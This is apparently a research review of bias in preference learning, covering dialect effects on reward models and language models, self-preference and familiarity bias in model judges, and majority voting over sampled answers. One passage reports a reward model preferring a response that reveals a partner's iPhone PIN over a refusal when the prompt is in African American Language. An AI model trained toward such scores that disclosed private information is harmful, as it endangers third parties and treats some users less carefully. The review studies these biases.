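Developers could also train separate reward models for different groups, or adapt one to each user. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, is designed to improve results for the least satisfied group. Either approach could help when people's preferences depend on their circumstances, as in the Pell Grant example, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that group labels can encourage stereotypes and that estimates from small groups are uncertain. If 30 percent of a random sample prefer a response, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 people and 9 points with 25. Describing the group in a prompt avoids training a new model, but it had very small effects on Elle's reward models, and most of them matched the groups better without the description.

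Individual users provide even less data. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), training a full model for each person is infeasible, so personalised methods describe each user with a few numbers learned from many people's preferences. This probably works best for users who resemble others in the data. Personalisation can also narrow the range of views a user sees. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, models covered fewer viewpoints when given information about the user's beliefs.

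A model can also present several views in one answer, an approach known as Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to do this by rewarding coverage of different perspectives, which it measures with a program that compares the meanings of sentences. This approach suits questions about values, but it is less helpful when the user needs a single decision, and it could make a false claim look like a reasonable alternative. Someone must also decide which views to include. The definition that Poole-Dayan and colleagues adopt accepts an answer if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Common views can therefore qualify without meeting the evidence condition that rare views must meet.

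## How dialect affects model loss and reward scores

A minority view may get a low reward because it is rare or because raters disagree with it. Dialect makes these causes easier to separate, since a sentence in AAL can have the same meaning as one in SAE. If reward models favour familiar wording for its own sake, they should give the AAL version a lower score. Pretraining data contains little AAL, partly because quality filters remove it, so language models should also have higher loss on it. Tests on matched texts strongly support the prediction about loss, but the results for rewards are mixed.

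### Reward models on translated responses

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models on RewardBench. Each item in this benchmark has a prompt and two responses, and a model gets the item right if it scores the better response higher. The researchers removed items containing code, which left 1,843, and translated the prompts and responses into African American Language (AAL) with two rule-based programs. One changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is" from "it is". The other respells words to reflect pronunciation, so "the" can become "deh".

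The models' accuracy on the SAE text ranged from 70 to 89 percent. All 17 did worse on the translations, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

In one item, the user asks for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. The better response is a refusal and the worse one is just "1234". One reward model scored the refusal higher in the SAE version, but scored "1234" higher in the AAL version, where the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues describe this as leaking private information, though the reward model only scores existing responses and did not disclose anything itself. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to be less careful with people who write in AAL.

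The same item shows a problem with the method, because the reward model scored a heavily altered good response against an unaltered bad one. The translated refusal mentions "deh owner of deh device", while "1234" has no words to translate. Other translations contain errors, such as "uploat" for "upload" and "inclusify" for "inclusive". In an earlier evaluation of the respelling program, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

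Mire and colleagues also compared the score of each response with the score of its translation. Every reward model scored the SAE versions higher on average. The effect sizes, which are the average differences in standard deviations, ranged from 0.44 to 1.03. When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models still scored SAE responses higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training on these rewards would encourage an assistant to answer AAL speakers in SAE.

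The results were very different for 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them AAL tweets with SAE rewrites. Six reward models favoured SAE, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant difference. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of SAE to 0.65 in favour of AAL. This test is also imperfect, because tweets are unlike an assistant's responses and the researchers had to score them with an empty prompt. Still, a general penalty for AAL should have appeared in these pairs too. Some of the large effect on RewardBench probably comes from the unnatural translations.

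The type of reward model may also matter. Five of the 17 were assistants trained directly on preference pairs. For these, the reward is the change in a response's log-likelihood during that training:

r(x, y) = ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x)

A response that is improbable both before and after training can still get a high reward, because the reward depends only on how much training changed its probability. Four of these five models favoured AAL in the human-written pairs, including the three with the strongest preference for it. The fifth had the strongest preference for SAE, so the formula does not determine which variety a model will favour.

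### The loss gap

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) followed matched texts through several stages of building and using a language model. The main dataset, ReDial, contains about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning that AAL speakers rewrote in AAL. Using human rewrites avoids the errors of rule-based translation, although people may not write as they normally would when rewriting a logic problem.

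Elle measured the loss (average negative log-likelihood per token) on each version. Nine base models with 1 to 12 billion parameters all had higher loss on AAL. The gap ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 nats per token and averaged 0.56, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.75. It was similar across the three model families and persisted in the larger models.

A model that has learned how often people use each variety should give AAL a lower probability when it has no information about the writer, so higher loss on AAL is not necessarily a fault. But once a text has begun in AAL, the model should give a higher probability to a continuation in AAL than to one in SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests this with 17,479 tweets in AAL and their SAE translations. It splits each text into an opening and a continuation, and measures the perplexity of each continuation after each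 opening. In all six models, the SAE continuation had lower perplexity even after an AAL opening. The preference for SAE was strongest for grammatical constructions such as "ain't nobody".

Part of that result may come from the translations. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote the SAE versions, and models usually predict machine-written text better than people's tweets. This objection applies less to Elle's comparison because people wrote the AAL versions of the problems.

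Elle also measured perplexity on passages that a rule-based program converted from SAE into five other varieties. Relative to the SAE originals, the median perplexity was 4.9 times as high for Singaporean English, 4.0 for Indian English, 3.1 for AAL, 2.1 for Appalachian English and 1.5 for Chicano English. These ratios depend partly on how many changes the program makes for each variety. The Singaporean and Indian versions also tended to use fewer tokens than the originals, which can raise the average loss per token.

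### Tokenization and gradients

One possible cause of the loss gap is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. It may store "building" as one token but break "buildin'" into three. To test whether this explains the difference, Elle gave nine post-trained models the same problems one character at a time. The accuracy gap between SAE and AAL grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant overall change. In 93 percent of pairs, the models' next-token predictions were also more uncertain for the AAL version, whichever way the text was split.

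Splitting words differently after training therefore does not remove the gap. But these models were trained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment does not show the effect of training a model on characters from the start.

Elle then examined gradients. A text's gradient describes how each of a model's parameters affects its loss on that text, and training uses it to update them. Elle compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and measured the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction. If a model learned only from meaning, the AAL and SAE versions of a problem should have nearly identical gradients. Their average similarity was 0.35, compared with 0.57 for pairs of unrelated SAE problems.

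The table compares AAL with SAE text damaged in several ways. The perplexity figures are medians for a larger set of models, so the AAL figure is slightly below the 1.75 given above.

| Text compared with the SAE original | Perplexity relative to SAE | Gradient similarity to SAE |
|---|---|---|
| AAL version | 1.65 | 0.35 |
| 15% of characters deleted | 2.06 | 0.36 |
| 5% extra characters inserted | 1.58 | 0.47 |
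| 5% of characters replaced | 1.36 | 0.50 |
| Random capital letters | 1.41 | 0.34 |
| Every other letter capitalised | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Elle concludes that models find AAL harder to learn from than unrelated SAE text. The gradients do not show this, because two updates can both be useful even if they point in different directions. Capitalising every other letter does not change the meaning and slightly lowers perplexity per token, yet it produced the least similar gradients. Gradient similarity therefore seems to depend strongly on which tokens a text contains. Unrelated problems from the same benchmark probably also share standard phrases and formatting, which would make their gradients more alike.

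### Accuracy on AAL problems

Post-trained models were 3.09 percentage points less accurate on problems written in AAL than on the SAE versions, while character noise and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by between 0.04 and 1.23 points. Deleting 15 percent of the characters raised perplexity more than rewriting the problem in AAL did, but lowered accuracy less, so a question's perplexity does not determine how badly a model answers it.

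A separate comparison of eight models, some of them larger, also found lower accuracy on AAL throughout. When the models reasoned step by step, the gap ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 91.1 percent on SAE and 88.0 percent on AAL.

Some of the gap could come from rewrites that made a problem less clear. Elle used another model to check that matched AAL and SAE texts were close in meaning, but ran this check on two other collections, not on the reasoning problems. Having AAL speakers solve both versions would directly test whether the rewrites were less clear.

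### Why rarity alone does not explain the rewards

With α estimated from HelpSteer, the typicality-bias formula predicts that a gap of 0.56 nats per token would lead raters to choose the SAE version of a response over an equally useful AAL version about 58 percent of the time. A reward model that learned this bias should consistently score AAL lower.

Elle's ten reward models each scored the correct answer to a problem twice, once after the SAE question and once after the AAL question. Five gave significantly higher scores after the SAE question, three after the AAL question, and two showed no significant difference. The difference also varied by task, with higher average scores after the SAE question for programming, higher average scores after the AAL question for logic and planning, and no significant difference for mathematics. The task effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard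 deviation.

This experiment changed only the question, while most of Mire and colleagues' comparisons changed the response. The two results are compatible, because a reward model's scores may depend little on the user's dialect and still be lower for replies in AAL.

Comparing scores across questions is also of limited use, because a lower score after an AAL question may have no effect on the assistant. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model that added 5 points to every response to one prompt would make the same predictions about their choices, and the ideal result of reinforcement learning would not change. The question's dialect matters if it changes the ranking of the possible responses, which Elle's test did not measure.

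In another test, Elle used the reward models to score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens that appeared only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on average than tokens that appeared only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". A simple penalty for rare words would produce the opposite result. But the two lists are not matched for meaning, and neither "wanna" nor "regardless" is a sensible answer to the question.

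Together with the human-written pairs, these results make it unlikely that reward models simply penalise text for being rare. A smaller bias that depends on context is still possible. A better test would use natural AAL and SAE responses to the same prompt and measure whether dialect still affects the reward after adjusting for log-likelihood and quality.

Elle trained no models, so the study shows where differences between dialects appear but not what causes them. Most reward models are built on language models that already predict AAL less well. Any bias in their scores could come from those language models, the preference data or both.

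### Dialect and judgements about the writer

Models can also use dialect as a cue to what a writer is like. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapts the matched-guise test from sociolinguistics for language models. In the original test, people hear the same passage in two accents and describe the speakers. The adapted test presents a tweet in AAL or SAE, without mentioning race, and measures which traits the model associates with its author.

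The models associated AAL with more negative traits, but expressed more positive stereotypes when a prompt mentioned African Americans directly. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), this gap was especially large for models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Post-training had apparently taught them to avoid negative statements about a named group without removing the associations that its dialect triggered. However, all the models tested in *Aligning to What?* (2025) also gave less favourable ratings when race was explicit.

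Later studies have extended the method to other tasks and varieties. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that models show more bias when they rate matched tweets together than when they rate them separately. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on adjectives relevant to housing, such as those a landlord might use about a tenant. All ten associated AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than SAE, and the associations were most negative overall for Nigerian Pidgin.

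Abdullah and Orji also found that models associated each variety with its own set of stereotypes. Unfamiliarity alone would be expected to produce a more general bias against nonstandard text. The models have probably learned specific associations from what people write about different groups, so making a dialect more common in the training data might not remove those associations.

### How post-training affects the dialect of replies

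In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ten open model lineages after each stage of training. They wrote 287 requests in SAE and converted them into six other varieties of English. They then measured how much of the difference between two versions of a request appeared in the model's replies, ignoring phrases copied from the user. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests, and 0 means they do not differ at all.

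The base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling and 0.022 for AAL. After preference training, it scored 0.058 for British spelling and close to zero for AAL. The models could still write AAL. When asked to reply in it, this one used AAL features at 57 percent of their rate in authentic text.

Kou and colleagues measured how preference training changed the likelihoods of paired replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in SAE. They adjusted for each reply's length and its likelihood before training. In all ten lineages, training was more favourable to matching British and Australian spelling than to matching AAL and Singlish, a variety spoken in Singapore. The average difference was small, at 0.020 nats per token.

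The adjustment makes rarity a less likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate a dialect's social status from the type of change. Matching British spelling may alter a few letters, while matching AAL changes grammar. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing some of the data. In the analysis they had originally planned, the effect was in the same direction in nine lineages but statistically clear in only two.

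Fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in two of the preference datasets contained recognisable dialect features. To test whether more dialect data would help, Kou and colleagues retrained OLMo-2-1B with extra pairs in which the preferred reply was in AAL or Singlish. Adding 20,000 pairs, or 14 percent of the total, made no measurable difference. With 60,000 pairs, a third of the total, the model matched users' dialects more often, but it also used dialect features in replies to people who had written in SAE.

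A more balanced dataset, which also penalised exaggerated dialect and dialect in replies to SAE users, largely avoided that problem. But the model still used some dialect when users explicitly asked for Standard English, and the method had a much smaller effect on Qwen3-8B. Changing the preference data can therefore change the dialect of replies, but how often a dialect appears in the data is only one factor.

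### What AAL speakers want from chatbots

Many AAL speakers may not want a chatbot to copy their dialect. In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) asked 12 university students who regularly used AAL to rate written conversations in which a chatbot replied in SAE or in light, medium or heavy AAL. Three language models produced the AAL versions. The SAE chatbot scored best on every measure, by especially wide margins on trustworthiness and suitability for its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAL increased.

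Poor imitation may explain some of this. The heavy versions averaged more than three phonetic respellings per turn, and raters said most of the models sounded like a young man, although the prompt described a middle-aged African American woman. In a test of spoken chatbots with eight raters, an African American voice using SAE wording did better than a standard American voice. Adding a little AAL to the wording also improved some ratings. Finch and colleagues studied a small group of students, who judged fixed conversations without talking to the chatbots.

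*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 498 AAL speakers. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, with suggestions from one simulated assistant that used AAL and another that used SAE. They relied slightly more on the SAE assistant (effect size 0.12) and trusted it more (0.19). When asked to choose between the two, they showed a clearer preference for the SAE assistant.

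Some participants found SAE clearer or more professional, and some thought the AAL assistant sounded fake or mocked Black culture. Others enjoyed it and said it sounded like them. GPT-4 had translated the suggestions into AAL, so Basoah and colleagues measured reactions to machine-generated AAL, which may differ from reactions to a person who speaks it. Kou and colleagues cite a survey in which Black American participants wanted to choose when a model uses AAL.

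Given these preferences, a reward for answering AAL speakers in SAE may suit many of them, even if it came from biased data. But the preferences do not justify a reward model that is worse at recognising a good response, or an assistant that solves fewer problems when the question is in AAL. They also do not mean that users want software to change their own writing. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah and Cunningham, 2025) studied 13 Black Americans who used AI writing tools. Participants valued the help with their writing style, but found it hurtful when the tools corrected AAL expressions or failed to recognise common names.

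## Whether model judges favour predictable text

Developers use model judges in place of human raters to rank finished models and label preference data. These judges tend to favour their own writing. In a medical comparison described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. This happened even when the judges were not told which model had written each answer, and telling them slightly reduced the effect. One possible explanation is that models give higher ratings to text they can easily predict, which includes text like their own. If so, they would also underrate good but unusual answers, whoever wrote them.

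### Comparing judges with people at each perplexity level

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They had eight of those models judge the same pairs, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight judges, and three judges slightly underrated their own answers.

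The researchers then computed the perplexity of both answers under each judge and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human raters chose the first answer. Four of the six judges they could test this way favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did newer models from the Llama family. If these predictable answers were simply better, people should have chosen them about as often as the judges did.

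Wataoka and colleagues also separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that did not. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. They concluded that self-preference is a preference for familiar text. They could not test this on GPT-4, the judge with the largest bias, because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to compute perplexity.

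The comparison with people also does not fully control for quality, because individual votes are noisy. Suppose the more predictable answer is better in 80 percent of pairs. A judge that picks the better answer 90 percent of the time will choose the predictable one in 74 percent of pairs, while a person who is right 70 percent of the time will choose it in 62 percent. The judge then seems biased towards predictable text even though it responds only to quality. This explanation is unlikely for the weakest judges in the study but more plausible for the newer Llama models.

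### Judges from the same model family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for the familiarity explanation. Judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) made 9,312 judgements comparing answers from those same families, and no judge rated its own answers.

The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers far more than other families' answers, but Qwen's answers were also the best overall. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Yi's answers, for example, received 49.7 percent support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1 percent from the other three. Across the four families, having a judge from the same family raised support by 6.7 percentage points.

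Judges also assigned higher probability to answers from their own model family. The average log-likelihood was −0.69 nats per token for these answers and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in the same-family answers. In a regression that controlled for several measures of quality and style, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about 1.35. Adding the difference in log-likelihood lowered this to 1.12. The regression coefficient fell by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

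Familiarity did not necessarily cause 61 percent of the preference, because likelihood may partly stand in for family membership or for qualities that the judge has good reason to reward. On a subset of pairs with human ratings, adjusting for those ratings left the family effect almost unchanged, which makes a simple difference in quality a less likely explanation. But the two raters agreed on only two-thirds of the pairs they labelled. The judges were also unreliable, choosing a different winner in 55 percent of cases when the order of the answers changed.

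Familiarity explains less in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), where a judge decides whether an answer meets each of several specific criteria. For example, a judge might decide whether a piece of code passes a particular test, which can be checked by running the code. The researchers divided how often judges wrongly passed their own failures by how often they wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

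If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should fall to 1 among answers that are about equally predictable. Pombal and colleagues calculated it for the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity under each of nine open judges. It was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical conversations and 0.94 for simple formatting instructions, the last not clearly different from 1. Self-preference therefore persisted for programming and, very slightly, for medical conversations. The ratios for less predictable answers were too uncertain to use because few of the judges' own answers were among them. Familiarity may still explain some of the remaining preference, since even the lowest quarter covers a range of perplexities and the judges' own answers may be concentrated at its most predictable end.

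Whether a judge recognised its own answers made more difference. In programming, the ratio was 1.88 when judges correctly identified an answer as their own and 0.72 when they did not. But recognition is hard to separate from familiarity, since a judge may identify an answer as its own partly because it can easily predict the text.

### A shared taste for model-written text

If judges favour what they can predict, they should favour their own text most. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) looked for this pattern in data from a 2025 study of "AI–AI bias", in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. The same five models had written the model descriptions, so each model judged its own text as well as text from the other four.

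All five model judges preferred model-written text much more than people did. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for human judges. Żatuchin adjusted for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge favoured model-written text in general. After this adjustment, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95 percent interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had a 97 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2 or 3.

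This result is compatible with a general preference for predictable text, because models may predict one another's writing better than people's. It does not support the further prediction that a model should favour its own text even more. However, the human-written alternative may have been so much less predictable that the model's slightly greater familiarity with its own text made no difference. The experiment did not measure perplexity, and all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

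Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording. Ten recent models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences, then rated one another's sets without knowing who had chosen them. The models' tastes were recognisable enough that a simple program could correctly identify which of the ten had chosen a set about half the time. After adjusting for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, the researchers still found no overall self-preference among the eight judges whose ratings distinguished usefully between sets.

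This fits the explanation that self-preference depends on familiar wording, and counts against the broader explanation that judges favour any content they would have chosen themselves. A second experiment showed that self-preference can also arise without any difference in familiarity. Judges rated the same selection about 0.4 points higher on average, on a seven-point scale, when it was labelled as their own rather than as another model's. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true.

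### Judging across languages

Translation changes how predictable a text is while keeping its meaning roughly the same. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to multiple-choice questions. When the question and one answer were in English and the other answer was in a different language, most of the models leaned towards the English answer, despite instructions to ignore the language.

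The correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for only about 9 to 16 percent of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, an English answer did better against a Chinese answer than against another English one. Language had the largest additional effect for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

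These figures may understate the role of perplexity. An answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the answers in each judge's style. Errors in the rewriting would weaken the measured correlation with perplexity and make language look more important. Some judges also performed near chance in Yoruba and Swahili, so their results may reflect poor comprehension rather than bias against the language.

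When judges score responses one at a time, they may favour responses in less familiar languages. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, tested four prompted judges and four reward models on the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic received some of the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. For the prompted judges, the highest- and lowest-scoring languages differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1-mini showed the same pattern.

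Across languages, responses with a higher total negative log-likelihood got higher scores, the opposite of what would happen if judges favoured predictable text. Tokenizers split some languages into more tokens, which raises this total, but the researchers found a similar relationship with measures of uncertainty that do not depend on tokens. Within a single language, the relationship varied with the task and the model. Language still affected scores after the researchers adjusted for likelihood.

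Comparisons within one language don't reveal this shift in scores, so judges that pick the better response over 90 percent of the time can still apply very different standards to different languages. For example, one reward model scored a poor response to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian. A filter with the same cutoff for both languages rejected the English version and accepted the Ukrainian one.

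One study compared languages side by side and the other scored each response separately, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges gave lower scores to languages with less training data, even when scoring responses one at a time. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the judge and the test, and perplexity alone does not predict it.

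### Following two model families through post-training

Post-training could make the problem worse by changing both how a model writes and how it judges. If training makes a model's stories more predictable and also teaches it to reward predictable stories, the model will, as a judge, give low scores to a model that learns to write more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used each family's base model and the checkpoint from each later stage of training as both writers and judges.

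Each checkpoint wrote 20 stories for each of ten prompts, such as "Write a very short story about the last phone call ever made". The researchers measured how predictable the stories were to the base model of the other family, which had no part in writing them. Post-training lowered the average negative log-likelihood by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and by 24 to 25 percent for Zephyr. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Zephyr's average from 2.105 to 1.581 nats per token, or from a perplexity of about 8.2 to 4.9. Nearly all the change came from supervised fine-tuning, and preference training added nothing further.

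For the judging test, each checkpoint compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Base models cannot reliably follow instructions, so the researchers ended the prompt with an unfinished sentence about which response was better and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

They then estimated how a story's chance of winning changed with each extra nat of surprise per token, adjusting for length. A negative slope in the table means that the judge preferred more predictable stories. The last two columns come from a separate competence test, in which judges compared a story with a copy whose words were shuffled.

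| Checkpoint | Slope when asked which is "better" | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | −0.057 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2 supervised fine-tuning | −0.048 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 preference training | −0.064 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2 reinforcement learning | −0.069 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr base | +0.024 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr supervised fine-tuning | +0.023 | 88% | 13% |
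| Zephyr preference training | +0.076 | 98% | 40% |

Training hardly changed how much the judges preferred predictable stories. For OLMo-2, the slope moved from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 at the end of training. Two stories in a typical pair differed by about 0.4 nats per token, so this change raised the more predictable story's chance of winning by about half a percentage point. No trained judge's estimated preference grew by as much as one percentage point.

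The experiment used only ten prompts, so it could have missed a somewhat larger change. The upper bound on the change was 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 for pairs with a wide gap in predictability. OLMo-2's base model had an estimated preference of only about 2.5 points, so the data cannot rule out that training doubled it. The judges never read stories from their own model family, so the experiment did not test self-preference.

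Training stage was also a confound, because the two stories in each pair always came from different stages and stories from later stages were usually more predictable. A judge that preferred the more predictable story might have been responding to some other effect of training. When the researchers adjusted for training stage, several of OLMo-2's slopes changed sign. They therefore claim only that training did not noticeably strengthen a preference for predictable stories, and leave open whether the judges have one.

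The wording of the question had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked which text was "more creative", every trained judge failed the competence test that both base models had passed. Most of them kept choosing "A" whichever story came first. The Zephyr judge with supervised fine-tuning preferred the scrambled text 87 percent of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. This preference is the opposite of a bias towards predictable text, and it would be just as harmful when evaluating creative writing. When asked about creativity, judges also gave more weight to length after training.

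### Why predictability is hard to separate from quality

To fix the problem with the pairs, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to get more and less predictable stories from a single model, Zephyr's final checkpoint. They tried three methods:

- They asked the model for a story to which it would give a probability of less than 10 percent. The resulting stories were no less predictable than usual, perhaps because the model turned to melodramatic subjects such as apocalypses and last phone calls.
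- They raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3. This added 0.77 nats per token on average, but some stories stopped making sense. In one, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and the story then asks why the river is missing from the map.
- They paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. The average gap was only 0.18 nats per token.

The two researchers then read four pairs from each of the last two methods without knowing which story was which. They had decided in advance that every story meant to be less predictable must score at least 3 out of 5 for coherence, with a median of at least 4, and both methods failed to meet this requirement. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower, compared with one of the eight more predictable ones. They preferred the more predictable story in six of the eight pairs and considered it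 more creative in six.

Eight pairs are too few to show how often predictability and quality go together, and four of them were deliberately extreme. But they show why a judge's preference for predictable text is not enough to establish bias. A judge that made the same choices as the human readers would have seemed to favour predictability, although it might only have been rejecting broken stories. For this reason, the researchers did not test any judges on these pairs.

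Perplexity did not locate the errors within the stories either. Of seven sentences that broke a story's logic, only one was among the most surprising quarter of its story's sentences. Many of the most surprising sentences were openings or expressed strange but acceptable ideas, such as "a bill for over a thousand cosmic surgeries".

### A test that could separate them

A better experiment would vary the predictability of responses while keeping their quality fixed, as Awuni and colleagues recommend. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest getting the less predictable stories from a stronger model or from people, and using human ratings to confirm their quality.

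*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a similar approach to separate quality from length. It compares a response with a version padded with filler, and a complete response with a shortened one. A judge that favours length alone will choose the longer text both times. Claude slightly preferred the unpadded response, and chose the complete one 96 percent of the time.

The same idea could work for predictability, using three kinds of pairs:

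| Pair | A judge that favours familiar text chooses | A judge that recognises quality chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good responses, one more predictable | The predictable response | Neither consistently |
| A sound but unusual response and a predictable one with an error | The predictable response | The unusual response |
| A sound, predictable response and an unusual one with an error | The predictable response | The predictable response |

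Researchers cannot use pairs of the last kind to tell the two judges apart, and they will get many such pairs if they raise the temperature to produce the less predictable texts. Mathematical proofs and computer programs would be good material for the other two kinds, because researchers can check whether an unusual solution is correct. They could also give the same pair to two model judges that differ in which response they predict more easily. Both judges would be comparing the same responses, so if each consistently preferred the one more familiar to it, familiarity would be a much more likely explanation than quality.

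## Majority voting among sampled answers

When a problem has a definite answer, as in maths, developers can sample many solutions and take a majority vote over their final answers instead of asking a model to judge them. The vote gives the right answer only if that is also the model's most typical answer. Pooling people's preferences also favours the majority, but questions of taste may have no right answer.

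### When the most common answer is correct

A model can reach the same answer through many chains of reasoning, each with a tiny probability. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that lead to it. The vote estimates which answer is most probable, and with enough samples it almost always returns that answer.

Majority voting can work even when the model is wrong most of the time. In both cases below, a single sample is correct 30 percent of the time.

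| | Errors scatter | Errors concentrate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Fourteen, at 5% each | One at 45%, others sharing 25% |
| Vote of 100 samples is correct | More than 99.9% | About 4% |
| Vote of very many samples is correct | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0% |
| Ten samples include a correct answer | 97% | 97% |

The last row is pass@10, which equals 1 − 0.7¹⁰ in both cases. When errors concentrate, the model nearly always produces the correct answer within ten attempts, but the majority vote discards it, and drawing more samples makes this worse.

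Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using Google's PaLM-540B. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. Voting suits school arithmetic well because there are many possible mistakes, and they tend to produce different numbers.

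### The jury theorem and correlated errors

The classical argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that each juror chooses between two options and is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the jury grows, and if p is below one half, it approaches 0. With p = 0.6, a jury of 11 is right 75 percent of the time and a jury of 101 about 98 percent.

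Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, because the program draws each without using the others. But p, the chance that a sample is correct, varies from question to question. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 60 percent accuracy overall. If it has a 60 percent chance on every question, voting over many samples brings it close to 100 percent. If it is always right on 60 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, voting changes nothing. In the second case, errors are perfectly correlated across the test, since one wrong sample means that every other sample for that question is wrong too.

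Developers can also collect votes from different models, hoping they make different mistakes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this still violates the independence condition because the models share so much training data. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which come from different companies, both answered 15 of their shared questions incorrectly. They chose the same wrong option on 10 of these, or 67 percent, compared with 31 percent expected by chance. Some wrong options may be more tempting, and a few of the official answers may be mistaken, but either would also mislead a vote.

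### How often voting backfires

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured the effect of voting on each GPQA Diamond question, using at least 64 samples per question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting counted as backfiring on a question if a vote over 64 samples had lower expected accuracy than a single sample, however small the difference.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
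|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Overall accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Overall accuracy, vote over 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |

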